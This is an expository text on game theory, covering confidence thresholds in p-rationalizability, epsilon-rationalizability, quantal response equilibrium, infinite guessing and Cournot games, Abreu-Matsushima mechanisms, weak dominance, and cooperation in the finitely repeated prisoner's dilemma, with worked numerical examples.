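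In the two-round game, the confidence threshold for p and the bound on ε can change independently. Raising row's payoff at BR from 89 to 890 raises the confidence threshold from 0.635 to 0.97, but TL remains the only prediction for any ε below 12. If instead row's payoff at BR stays at 89 and column's payoff from L is only 1 higher than from R, whatever row does, the confidence threshold stays at 0.635, but ε must be below 1 for TL to be the only prediction.

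### From high confidence to small losses

If players are confident enough in each other's rationality, every strategy they might rationally choose is also nearly optimal in this sense. Suppose all payoffs lie between −M and M. Proposition 4 of Germano and colleagues states that every p-rationalizable strategy is ε-rationalizable when

p ≥ 1/(1 + ε/(2M)).

When M = 1, p must be at least about 0.952 for ε = 0.1 and at least about 0.995 for ε = 0.01.

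The proof compares the two procedures round by round. Suppose that after some round, every strategy on the p-rationalizable list is also on the ε-rationalizable list. If a strategy a stays on the p-rationalizable list in the next round, it is a best reply to a belief that gives the opponents' remaining strategies some probability q ≥ p. We split this belief into what the player expects if her opponents play remaining strategies and what she expects if they don't.

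Let g be the amount by which an alternative b beats a if the opponents play remaining strategies. If they don't, a can beat b by at most 2M. Since a is a best reply to the whole belief,

q × g ≤ (1 − q) × 2M.

So g is at most 2M(1 − q)/q, which is at most 2M(1 − p)/p because q is at least p. The condition on p makes this at most ε. So strategy a is an ε-best reply to the first part of the belief, which gives probability 1 to strategies on the ε-rationalizable list, and a stays on that list too.

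No bound lower than this one works for every game, but in a particular game it may require more confidence than necessary. The proof still works if 2M is replaced by the largest difference between any two payoffs of the same player. This difference is 53 in the two-round game, and ε can be anything below 12, so the proposition guarantees TL when p is above 53/65, or about 0.815. The exact threshold is 0.635. The proposition requires a higher p because ε must be smaller than column's loss from playing R, while p-rationalizability removes R however small that loss is.

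The converse of the proposition fails. In this game, R costs column only 0.05, whatever row does:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | −1, 0.95 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 0.95 |

If ε is 0.1, R survives, and so does B, which is the row player's best reply to R, so all four strategies are ε-rationalizable. But R is strictly dominated, so it is not p-rationalizable at any p. The row player must then believe with probability at least p that the column player will choose L. Switching from B to T gains 1 against L and loses 1 against R, so B is also eliminated when p is above one half. Only T and L therefore remain when players are 60% sure of each other's rationality, whereas certainty that everyone is within 0.1 of optimal eliminates no strategies.

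### Small losses in correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium can allow a margin too. In an ε-correlated equilibrium, a player who learns only her own part of the combination cannot gain more than ε, on average, by switching. In the notation used earlier, this requires

Σ π(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ −ε × π(a)

for every strategy a and every alternative b, where π(a) is the total probability that she plays a. A looser definition limits only her average gain over the whole game, so she may make a very costly mistake if she makes it rarely.

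The p-rational outcomes of Germano and Zuazo-Garin always meet the looser definition with ε = (1 − p)D, where D is the largest difference between any two payoffs of the same player. This is because a player is rational with probability at least p, and she gains nothing by switching when she is rational and at most D when she is not.

These outcomes can be far from meeting the stricter definition. In the 0.9-rational outcome of the two-round game, row plays B by mistake one time in ten and gives up 19.6 each time, an average of 1.96 per game. If both players instead make independent mistakes one time in a hundred, her average loss falls to about 0.26, but she gives up more with each mistake, 26.3, because column is now more likely to play L.

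Some ε-correlated equilibria are not p-rational outcomes. In the game where playing R lowers the column player's payoff by 0.05, always playing BR is a 0.05-correlated equilibrium under both definitions. But the column player is irrational every time, so this is not a p-rational outcome for any positive p.

### Confidence that depends on the size of the mistake

A belief can include both kinds of doubt. In *Common belief in approximate rationality*, Mounir, Perea and Tsakas (2018) assume that, for every ε, a player assigns probability at least F(ε) to her opponent being ε-rational, meaning that his choice is within ε of optimal given his beliefs. Each player has such a function, and the functions are common knowledge. The main result is a recursive procedure that finds the beliefs players can hold under common belief in this condition.

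If F equals p for every loss below the largest possible, the condition is mutual p-belief in rationality. If F jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value of ε, players are certain that their opponents are ε-rational.

In the two-round game, the column player never plays R unless he is willing to give up at least 12 in payoff. So if the row player is more than 63.5% sure that he gives up no more than, say, 11, her best reply is T. She can hold this belief even if she thinks he almost never plays exactly optimally.

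### Quantal response equilibrium

An analyst may also expect people to make a mistake more often the less it lowers their payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a model of this kind, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. A random shock raises or lowers each strategy's expected payoff, and the player chooses the strategy whose payoff is then highest. In equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about how often others choose each strategy.

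In the common logit version, the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, and for any two strategies a and b of the same player,

P(a)/P(b) = exp(λ × [expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b]).

The number λ measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0, all strategies are equally likely. At λ = 0.1, a player chooses a strategy with a payoff 10 lower about 37% as often as the better one, and a strategy with a payoff 50 lower less than 1% as often.

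Solving these equations for the two-round game gives:

| λ | Column plays L | Row plays T | They reach TL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When λ is about 0.031, column plays L with probability 47/74, and row is equally likely to play T or B. Under mutual p-belief, row could switch from always playing T to always playing B at this point, whereas in the logit model her behaviour changes gradually with λ.

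We can interpret the shocks in two ways. In the original version, now called structural, they are real differences in what people want, so everyone is rational. In the other version, called regular, payoffs are fixed and players respond to them imperfectly, so unusual choices are mistakes.

### What players know about the shocks

In quantal response equilibrium, players correctly predict how often others choose each strategy. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, ask what follows without this assumption. They study the structural version and treat each player as drawn from a large population. Nobody sees another person's shock, but the distribution of shocks is common knowledge. People are rational, and there is common belief in rationality.

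These assumptions lead to a form of elimination that narrows down the frequency of each strategy. Here is how it works in the two-round game with logit shocks and λ = 0.1:

| Step | Possible frequency |
|---|---|
| Column plays L, whatever he expects of row | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Row plays T, taking this into account | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| Column plays L, taking that into account | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Row plays T, taking that into account | 0.87 to 0.88 |

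At the first step, 77% of column players choose L even if they are sure that row will play B, because their shocks do not favour R enough to make up for its payoff being 12 lower. If they are sure that row will play T, 92% choose L. Further steps narrow the ranges for L and T to their equilibrium frequencies of about 90.5% and 88.1%, so nobody in this game has to predict those frequencies correctly in advance.

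Liu and Maccheroni prove that every quantal response equilibrium survives this procedure, but other frequencies may survive too. For games with two strategies per player, they give a condition under which the lower bounds reach the lowest equilibrium frequencies. The two-round game meets this condition because T becomes more attractive when L is played more often, and vice versa. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Matching pennies fails it, but if each shock is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the lower bound for each side of the coin rises from 0.28 to 0.40 to 0.45 and on towards the equilibrium frequency of one half.

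In another version of matching pennies, the row player gets 9 instead of 1 when both choose heads, and the shocks are much smaller (logit with λ = 5). The lower bounds then stay close to zero, so almost any frequencies are possible even though there is only one equilibrium. In larger games, frequencies other than the equilibria usually survive too.

In a later revision of this work, *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021, revised 2024), Liu and Maccheroni also consider players who do not know the exact distribution and have common belief only that it is monotone, as extreme value distributions are. The possible choice frequencies then include those of rank-dependent choice equilibrium, a variant of quantal response equilibrium with no parameter to estimate.

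An analyst must also decide which shocks to allow. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that a quantal response equilibrium can fit any distribution of behaviour in any game, even under some strong limits on the shocks. In the two-round game, for example, suppose a shock favours R by 25 with probability 0.9 and L by 225 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, but column plays the dominated strategy R 90% of the time.

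The logit version restricts behaviour, but not always plausibly. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) notes that it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two strategies do not depend on which others are available. A player who is indifferent between two strategies chooses each half the time, but listing one of them twice raises its total probability to two thirds. Duplicating a strategy does not affect p-rationalizability or ε-rationalizability in this way.

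### Choosing a model

The predictions for a dominated strategy differ most when its cost changes. The table below shows how often column may play R in the two-round game, and in versions where playing R costs him a tenth or ten times as much:

| Cost of R to column | 0.9-rational outcomes | ε-rationalizability, ε = 5 | Logit, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.4 | at most 10% | any share | 46% |
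| 12 to 24 | at most 10% | never | 9% |
| 120 to 240 | at most 10% | never | almost never |

Mutual p-belief suits mistakes whose frequency has little to do with how much they reduce the player's payoff, such as misreading the instructions or pressing the wrong button. It also suits players who may have quite different goals from those in the payoff table. An analyst who uses it needs to estimate how often these cases occur, but not which strategies people choose in them.

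An analyst has more reason to use ε when people ignore small differences in payoff, or when the payoffs are known only to within a certain margin. If every payoff in the table is within 5 points of the true one, a rational player gives up at most 10 points according to the table. This is below the limit of 12 in the two-round game, so the analyst can still predict TL.

Quantal response equilibrium is more useful for predicting how often people choose each strategy, if there is enough data to estimate λ. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* reports significant experimental evidence that people's choices are partly random but respond to payoffs. In some of the games, people also differed in how strongly they responded and underestimated how strongly others responded, so a model with a single λ that everyone knows may fit those games poorly.

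## What happens when there are very many strategies?

Every finite game has a threshold below 1, but a game with infinitely many strategies may have none. Then, however close p is to 1, the p-rationalizable strategies may include some that ordinary elimination removes. The important quantity in such games is the distance between these extra strategies and the ones that survive ordinary elimination.

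### A guessing game

Two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. Each loses the square of the distance between their own number and r times the other's, where r is a fixed fraction below 1. A player who picks x when the other picks y gets a payoff of −(x − ry)².

With squared losses, a player's best reply is r times the number she expects on average. No one expects an average above 1, so the first round of ordinary elimination removes every number above r. The second removes every number above r², the third every number above r³, and so on. Only 0 survives all the rounds.

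Now suppose the players have some doubt about each other. If the remaining numbers run from 0 to m, the highest average a player can expect is pm + (1 − p), which she reaches by putting probability p on m and the rest on 1. The next round therefore lowers the upper limit to r(pm + 1 − p). The limit stops falling when this equals m, which gives

m = r(1 − p)/(1 − rp).

Every number from 0 to m is p-rationalizable, because a player who expects less than the highest possible average has a lower best reply. The upper limits are:

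| Confidence p | r = 2/3 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.474 | 0.908 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.497 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.090 |

The limit is positive at every p below 1, so this game has no threshold. Players who are 99% sure that the others are rational still choose numbers very close to 0 when r = 2/3, but when r = 0.99 the same confidence rules out only the upper half of the range.

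### How a small doubt grows

If a player is 99% sure that her opponent is rational, her doubt has only a small direct effect on her number. If she expects 0 from a rational opponent and 1 from an irrational one, her best reply is r(1 − p), or about 0.01 when r and p are both 0.99. But a rational opponent can reason the same way and also choose 0.01, so she should go a little higher, and so should he. Each increase is rp times the previous one, so the total increase is the direct effect multiplied by 1/(1 − rp). This multiplier is 2.5 when r = 2/3 and p = 0.9, but about 50 when r and p are both 0.99.

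Rational players can end up at the upper limit. Suppose each player independently has probability 1 − p of being committed to the number 1, and both know this. If an uncommitted player expects other uncommitted players to choose m, her best reply is also m. When r and p are both 0.99, both players are uncommitted 98% of the time, and they then both choose about 0.497 rather than 0.

The p² bound still applies here to the probability that both players choose a number from 0 to m. For r = 2/3 and p = 0.9, both players choose at most 1/6 at least 81% of the time. But at every p below 1, we can't guarantee any positive probability that both choose exactly 0.

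Players can also fall short of common knowledge by being completely certain of each other's rationality for only a limited number of orders of belief. Hu's 2004 paper shows that rationalizability is robust to both kinds of shortfall under general conditions, including in infinite games. In the guessing game with r = 0.99, common 0.99-belief in rationality narrows the range about as much as 69 rounds of ordinary elimination. With r = 2/3, common 0.9-belief narrows it more than four rounds would but less than five.

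### The step that fails

The proof for finite games relies on the largest of finitely many confidence levels, each below 1. If there are infinitely many levels, there may be no largest one, and they can come as close to 1 as we like.

In the guessing game, each positive number up to r has its own confidence level above which it drops out. Solving the formula for p gives this level for a number x as

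(r − x)/(r(1 − x)).

With r = 2/3, the confidence level needed to eliminate a number is about 0.944 for 0.1, 0.995 for 0.01 and 0.9995 for 0.001. High enough confidence eliminates any given positive number, but no level short of certainty eliminates them all.

Having very many strategies can rule out a threshold even when elimination takes only two rounds. Suppose the column player loses the square of his own number, so that 0 is his dominant choice, while the row player still wants to match r times the column player's number. Ordinary elimination leaves the column player with only 0 in the first round and the row player with only 0 in the second. At any p below 1, however, the row player may have reason to choose any number up to r(1 − p).

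### What remains true

Hu proves that in any game with compact strategy sets, the strategies that players may choose under common p-belief in rationality, called p-rationalizable strategies, come close to the rationalizable ones as p approaches 1. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, as the interval from 0 to 1 does. For example, there is some p below 1 at which every p-rationalizable strategy lies within 0.01 of a rationalizable one. The theorem does not imply that the two sets coincide for any p below 1.

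When payoffs are continuous, a short argument shows why this holds. The set of p-rationalizable strategies shrinks as p rises, but some strategies stay in it for every p below 1. For each such p, each of these strategies is a best reply to some belief that gives the opponents' p-rationalizable strategies probability at least p. Because the strategy sets are compact, we can choose a sequence of these beliefs that converges as p rises towards 1. The strategy is still a best reply to the limiting belief, which gives probability 1 to opponents' strategies that are also p-rationalizable for every p below 1. Ordinary elimination therefore never removes any of these strategies, because each is a best reply to a belief that opponents play only strategies of the same kind. So they are all rationalizable, and any strategy that is not rationalizable must leave the set before p reaches 1. Compactness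 also ensures that the p-rationalizable set converges to the set of rationalizable strategies.

Without compactness, the prediction may not improve at all as confidence rises. In the two-round game from earlier, the threshold rises with row's payoff at BR. Suppose column has infinitely many versions of R, which all give him the same payoffs as R but give row 89, 890, 8,900 and so on when she plays B. L still dominates them all, so a row player who is certain of column's rationality plays T. If she has any doubt, she can assign that probability to a version whose payoff is high enough to make B her best reply. B therefore stays on her list at every p below 1.

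The theorem applies to the Cournot model of competition between two firms, and the convergence is quick. Each firm chooses how much to produce. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, production costs nothing, and each firm can make at most 1/2, which is what a monopolist would choose. A firm's best reply is (1 − q)/2, where q is its rival's expected output. Ordinary elimination leaves only 1/3 for each firm. At p = 0.9 the p-rationalizable outputs run from about 0.313 to 0.359, and at p = 0.99 from about 0.331 to 0.336.

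With a third firm, confidence in the others' rationality no longer narrows the range of possible outputs. Every output from 0 to 1/2 is a best reply to some pair of outputs in the same range, so elimination stops there even under common knowledge of rationality. Weinstein and Yildiz (2011), in *Sensitivity of equilibrium behavior to higher-order beliefs in nice games*, similarly conclude that in a Cournot game with many firms, an analyst can never robustly rule out any output below the monopoly level, because equilibrium choices are so sensitive to what firms believe about one another's beliefs.

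### From a few numbers to infinitely many

Real choices usually come in steps, such as cents or whole units, so the game is finite and must have a threshold if the strategies are few or many. To see what happens as the steps get smaller, suppose players in the guessing game must pick a multiple of s, and let r be 0.4. A player now chooses the permitted number nearest to 0.4 times the average she expects. (With r above one half, s would be the nearest permitted number to r times s, so both 0 and s would survive ordinary elimination.)

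The last number to go is s itself. When only 0 and s remain, the highest average a player can expect is ps + (1 − p). She has no reason to choose s if 0.4 times this average is less than s/2, which means

p > (0.4 − 0.5s)/(0.4(1 − s)).

The confidence threshold is about 0.972 for steps of 0.1 and 0.997 for steps of 0.01. The most doubt players can have is s/(4(1 − s)), where s is the step size, so making the steps ten times smaller cuts that maximum to roughly a tenth.

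But missing the threshold matters less as the steps get smaller. The table shows the highest number that a rational player might choose:

| Confidence p | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.01 | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0066 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 |

When players choose numbers in steps of 0.01, p = 0.99 is below the threshold, yet they can only choose 0 or 0.01. The list of strategies still changes in jumps, but each jump adds a number next to those already on it. An analyst who relied on the threshold alone would reject a prediction that is wrong by at most 0.01. The error can't be called small in this sense when strategies have no natural distance between them, as with T and B in the two-round game.

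### A mechanism with many rounds

Some economists have designed games that depend on long chains of elimination. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, consider a planner who wants a particular outcome for each set of preferences a group's members might have. They show that with three or more players, under very weak conditions, the planner can design a finite game in which the strategies that survive elimination produce the desired outcome with probability as close to 1 as the planner likes.

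A two-player version shows how the design works. Each player chooses red or blue. Each gets 200 if both choose red, 100 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. The planner wants both to choose blue, although both prefer red. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, describe a mechanism that divides the game into ten pieces, each worth a tenth of the original payoffs. The players simultaneously submit lists of ten choices, one for each piece. The player whose first red comes earlier in the list pays a fine of 50, and both pay if their first reds come at the same place.

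A list that starts with red is strictly dominated by the same list with blue in first place. If the other player also starts with red, switching to blue costs 20 but avoids the fine of 50. If he starts with blue, switching gains at least 10. Once both players can rule out red in first place, the same argument rules it out in second place, and after ten rounds only the all-blue list survives. With T pieces, any fine above 200/T is enough. A planner who divides the game into 1,000 pieces can therefore use a fine of just over 0.2, which nobody pays in equilibrium.

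In *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* (1992), Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would reason this far. They expected players of this coordination game to abandon iterated dominance and choose red, the focal point. Abreu and Matsushima answered in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992) that the logic of iterated elimination is accepted in conventional decision theory. They also argued that the paradoxes critics raise about common knowledge of rationality do not undermine the mechanism, because the players move simultaneously.

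Abreu and Matsushima's argument holds up better under common p-belief than one might expect. Suppose that, in any round after the first, a player changes his earliest red to blue. If the other player's list has not been eliminated, the change gains at least 10. If the other player has chosen red earlier, which he would do only by mistake or from distrust, there is no fine to avoid and the change loses at most 20. The round therefore removes the original list whenever 10p is greater than 20(1 − p), so any p above 2/3 is enough. With more pieces, the gain and the loss shrink together, so the same threshold holds for 1,000 pieces, provided the fine is at least 300/T.

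This calculation assumes that a player gives probability p to the whole chain of beliefs. With ten pieces, the chain has nine links: the other player is rational, he trusts her enough to act on her rationality, and so on. If she judges each link separately, she may need to be about 96.3% sure of each to be more than two thirds sure that all nine hold. With 1,000 pieces, she may need to be about 99.97% sure of each of 999 links. Glazer and Rosenthal's doubts are much more reasonable if people judge the links separately.

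The mechanism also depends on players caring about small gains. If both players choose red throughout, each could gain F − 200/T by delaying red by one place, where F is the fine and T is the number of pieces. This gain is 30 points with ten pieces and a fine of 50, but only 0.1 points with 1,000 pieces and a fine of 0.3. Players who ignore so small a gain can stay with red and collect almost 200 each. Using many pieces to keep the fine small therefore leaves the required confidence at 2/3 but gives players almost no reason to follow the argument.

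Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the dispute with students, using payoffs of 480 and 240 and a fine of 90. They divided the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces. With 8 or 12 pieces, only the all-blue list survives elimination, and by the same calculation as before, confidence above 2/3 is enough. Yet in the last seven rounds of those sessions, only one list in thirty was entirely blue. Students typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red, however long the list was. With four pieces, where elimination does not single out all blue, nearly everyone chose it by the end.

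Katok and colleagues found a similar pattern with ten pieces and a fine of 50. About 95% of the lists avoided starting with red, but only 15% of games ended with both players choosing all blue. That share rose from zero in the first paid round, which had 43 games, to 30% in the last, as players gained experience against changing opponents.

These players may have been rational. Someone who expects her opponent to switch to red after three blues does best to switch after four. Since nearly all players avoided the dominated lists, each could reasonably have been well over two thirds sure that her opponent would too. They seem to have lacked either confidence in the later steps of the argument or the habit of reasoning that far.

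Sefton and Yavaş also tried a game in which all blue gave both players the better outcome but was the riskier choice. With 12 pieces, about 38% of lists were entirely blue, while with 8 pieces none were by the final round. The longer chain of elimination worked better than the shorter one, as Abreu and Matsushima's argument implies, though most players still did not follow it to the end.

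## Does the result extend to weak dominance and to games played in stages?

The result extends only partly to weak dominance. One strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower and sometimes higher. Suppose that in the two-round game, column's payoff from R when row plays T were 51 instead of 27. L would then weakly dominate R, because the two give column the same payoff against T and L gives 12 more against B. Ordinary elimination would remove nothing, because R is a best reply for a column player who is certain that row will play T, and B is row's best reply to R.

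To remove R, we also need to assume caution. A player is cautious if she gives every strategy of her opponents positive probability. A cautious column player thinks B is possible, so he expects more from L than from R. In a finite game, the weakly dominated strategies are exactly those that are not a best reply to any cautious belief, so rational and cautious players avoid them. Once we remove R, the row player's comparison is the same as in the original game, and we can eliminate B when p is above 47/74.

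Here the tie came in the first round, where caution was enough to break it. A tie in a later round is harder to break. The confidence required is ℓ/(ℓ + δ), where ℓ is the replacement's largest loss and δ is its smallest gain. A tie makes δ zero, which raises the required confidence to 1, or certainty.

### A second weak round that fails

Schulte (2003), in *Respect for Public Preferences and Iterated Backward Inference*, uses a short version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. Player 1 can take, which ends the game, or leave. If she leaves, Player 2 can take or leave. If he leaves too, Player 1 chooses once more, and the game ends. The payoffs are these, with Player 1's first:

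| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Take at once | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Leave, then take | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Leave twice | 2, 4 | 0, 2 |

For Player 1, "leave, then take" weakly dominates "leave twice". (A mixture of "leave, then take" and taking at once strictly dominates "leave twice", so this round doesn't need caution.) With "leave twice" gone, taking weakly dominates leaving for Player 2. Taking pays him 2 instead of 1 if Player 1 leaves and then takes, and makes no difference if she takes at once, because he never gets to move. If we also remove leaving for Player 2, Player 1 should take at once. Iterated weak elimination therefore gives the same answer as backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back to the first.

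The second round depends on a tie, because Player 2's choice doesn't affect his payoff if Player 1 takes at once. Suppose Player 2 is 99% sure that Player 1 will do so, and assigns most of the other 1% to "leave twice". In that 1%, leaving usually pays him 4 and taking pays 2, so he should leave. In general, he should leave if he thinks "leave twice" is more than half as likely as "leave, then take". Raising his confidence from 99% to 99.9999% changes nothing, because it makes both of these strategies less likely without changing their relative likelihood.

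Both players can then leave even though they are rational, cautious and highly confident in each other. Imagine four people, two for each role:

| Person | What this person is 99% sure the other player will do |
|---|---|
| Player 1 who leaves, then takes | leave |
| Player 2 who leaves | take at once |
| Player 1 who takes at once | take |
| Player 2 who takes | leave, then take |

Each person is 99% sure of facing the person in the next row, and the person in the last row is 99% sure of facing the one in the first. The Player 2 who leaves assigns most of his remaining 1% probability to "leave twice". All four choose best replies, and their rationality and caution are common 0.99-belief. If the people in the first two rows meet, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 1.

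These four people cannot have a common prior, because each would have to be at least 99 times as likely as the person in the row above, all the way round the loop. With a common prior and mutual p-belief in rationality, Player 1 leaves in at most a share 10(1 − p) of games. She leaves twice only by mistake, so with probability at most 1 − p. When Player 2 leaves rationally, he must face "leave, then take" at most twice as often as "leave twice", so he rationally leaves against "leave, then take" in at most 2(1 − p) of games. He leaves by mistake in at most another 1 − p. Player 1 therefore rationally chooses "leave, then take" and Player 2 leaves in at most 3(1 − p) of games. Her choice is rational only if he leaves at least a third of the time, so she makes it rationally in at most 9(1 − p) of games, and her own mistakes add at most 1 − p. At p = 0.99, she takes at once in at least 90% of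 games.

### One weak round, then strict rounds

In *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, Börgers (1994) studies finite games in which players are rational and cautious, and in which these facts are approximately common knowledge, meaning common p-belief for p close to 1. He shows that players can choose a given combination of strategies under these assumptions if and only if the strategies survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which is one round of weak elimination followed by repeated strict elimination. In the centipede game, this procedure removes only "leave twice". In the version of the two-round game where R gives a payoff of 51, it leaves only TL.

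Dekel and Gul's outline of the proof begins with the round that removes weakly dominated strategies, which follows from each player's own rationality and caution. Each player is then at least p sure that the others have avoided such strategies too. The later rounds remove only strictly dominated strategies, so the earlier argument for a threshold below 1 applies to them unchanged.

Dekel and Gul point out that it is contradictory to assume common certainty that everyone is rational and cautious. A cautious player gives positive probability to everything her opponents could do, including strategies that no rational player would choose, so she can't be certain that they are rational. Common p-belief avoids the contradiction because it leaves a little probability for every strategy.

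Another approach is to drop caution and assume it is common knowledge that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy. Hillas and Samet (2014), in *Weak Dominance*, prove that this assumption does not justify iterated weak elimination either. The assumption rules out certain combinations of strategies, by a process Stalnaker described in 1994.

The procedure originally came from studying players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, accepted full iterated weak elimination, provided that players apply it to the game they actually face. In that game, an opponent probably has the payoffs in the table but may have others. For example, suppose that both players have the payoffs in the table in 98% of cases, only the first does in 1%, and only the second does in 1%. A player without these payoffs is indifferent between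 all outcomes. A player who has them is then about 99% sure that the other does too.

In the centipede game, an indifferent Player 1 might plan to leave twice, so an ordinary Player 2 can't treat that strategy as impossible, and the second round of weak elimination never starts. Dekel and Fudenberg prove that as doubts about payoffs shrink to zero, the strategies that ordinary players may choose are exactly those that survive their procedure. Small doubts can break a tie but can't reverse a strict preference. An analyst who applies a second round of weak elimination therefore rules out behaviour that the same method would allow in an almost identical game.

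### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Ties like Player 2's are common in games played in stages, because a strategy also specifies what to do in situations that never arise. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma played a fixed number of times. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, so a player always gets more within a round by defecting.

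Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma twice, see the first-round choices before the second round, and add up their payoffs. Under backward induction, both defect in the second round whatever happened in the first, so neither has anything to gain by cooperating in the first. But ordinary elimination does not predict constant defection even under common certainty of rationality, so no threshold of confidence in rationality can guarantee it, even though the game is finite.

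An opponent might defect in the first round and cooperate in the second only if the other player cooperated in the first. Cooperating and then defecting earns 0 + 5 = 5 against this opponent, while constant defection earns 1 + 1 = 2, so cooperating and then defecting is a best reply. The opponent's strategy is itself a best reply to constant defection, because a player who always defects never triggers the second-round cooperation. Constant defection is a best reply to itself. Each of these three strategies is therefore a best reply to one of the three, so strict elimination removes none of them at any p.

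The rewarding strategy survives only because of a tie. A cautious player thinks the other might cooperate first, and rewarding that would lower his own payoff for no return. The round of weak elimination therefore removes every strategy that ever cooperates in the second round of play. Defecting first gains at least 1 against the strategies that remain but loses up to 3 against an opponent who would still reward cooperation, so cooperating first is eliminated when p is above 3/4. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure then leaves only constant defection.

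With three rounds, cooperation is possible again. Suppose the opponent defects in the first round, cooperates in the second only if the other player cooperated in the first, and defects in the third. Against this opponent, cooperating once and then defecting earns 0 + 5 + 1 = 6, while constant defection earns 3. Caution no longer removes the opponent's strategy, because if someone unexpectedly cooperates in the first round, it may be sensible to cooperate in the second in the hope that this person will return the favour in the third. The rounds of strict elimination do not remove the opponent's strategy either, because it again ties with constant defection against a player who always defects.

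Dekel and Fudenberg found the same difference between two and three rounds. They explain that cooperation here requires the players' beliefs to differ. One player takes first-round cooperation as a sign that the other has unusual payoffs, while the other actually has ordinary payoffs and cooperates to exploit that belief. In a Nash equilibrium, they note, expectations must agree, and players with ordinary payoffs still defect throughout if the doubt about payoffs is small enough.

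A common prior has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that when the game is repeated a finite number of times, every correlated equilibrium leads to defection in every round. As p approaches 1, p-rational outcomes approach the correlated equilibria, so for any given number of rounds, players with a common prior almost always defect if they are confident enough. The level of confidence they need depends on the number of rounds.

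### A small chance of a tit-for-tat player

In a long game, even a slight chance that the opponent will cooperate can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose column thinks there is a 1% chance that row plays tit-for-tat, which means that she cooperates first and then copies his previous move, and a 99% chance that she always defects. He could cooperate until she defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. Compared with always defecting, this strategy loses him 1 point if she always defects and gains him 2(N − 1) points over N rounds if she plays tit-for-tat. It gives him a higher expected score if the game has at least 51 rounds.

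*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses the game when column gives probability δ to a row player who can only play tit-for-tat. A rational row player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. The paper studies sequential equilibria, in which each player's strategy is optimal from every point onwards, given beliefs that follow from the equilibrium strategies and what has happened so far.

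If row ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that she is rational, and from then on both defect. Compared with constant defection, departing therefore gains her at most 4 points, from one last round in which she defects and he cooperates. To see what she gains by continuing, consider what column can get. If he has just cooperated and n rounds are left, he can gain at least 2δn − 1 by cooperating until she defects. If he has just defected, he must first win back her cooperation, which costs him at most one more point. By copying his moves, row keeps her total within 5 points of his. After allowing for these costs, she gains at least 2δ(n − 2) − 8 by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat. This is more than 4 when

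n > 2 + 6/δ.

A rational row player behaves exactly like tit-for-tat while more than 602 rounds remain if δ = 0.01, or more than 62 if δ = 0.1. Column may still defect occasionally, but Kreps and colleagues prove that the total number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on δ and the payoffs, not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate almost all the time. They add that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer than the formula guarantees.

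This is consistent with the earlier result about confident players with a common prior. For any fixed number of rounds, a small enough δ brings back constant defection, but adding rounds without reducing δ brings back cooperation. A player who is 99% sure that her opponent is rational may be confident enough for constant defection in a game of two rounds but far from confident enough in a game of a thousand.

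Cooperation can also survive when column knows that row is rational, as long as row isn't sure that he knows. She then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to make him think she is committed to it, and he acts as if he believes this because he also gains. Kreps and colleagues show that the same pattern can occur at higher orders of belief. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

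The 1982 paper aimed to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of the game. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of behaviour.

### Beliefs after a surprise

In a game played in stages, a player may see something he thought almost impossible. His initial confidence then does little to limit what he believes next. In the centipede game, suppose Player 2 is 99% sure that Player 1 is rational and will take at once. If she passes instead, only the other 1% remains possible. If he had assigned all of that 1% to her being irrational, he is now certain that she is irrational.

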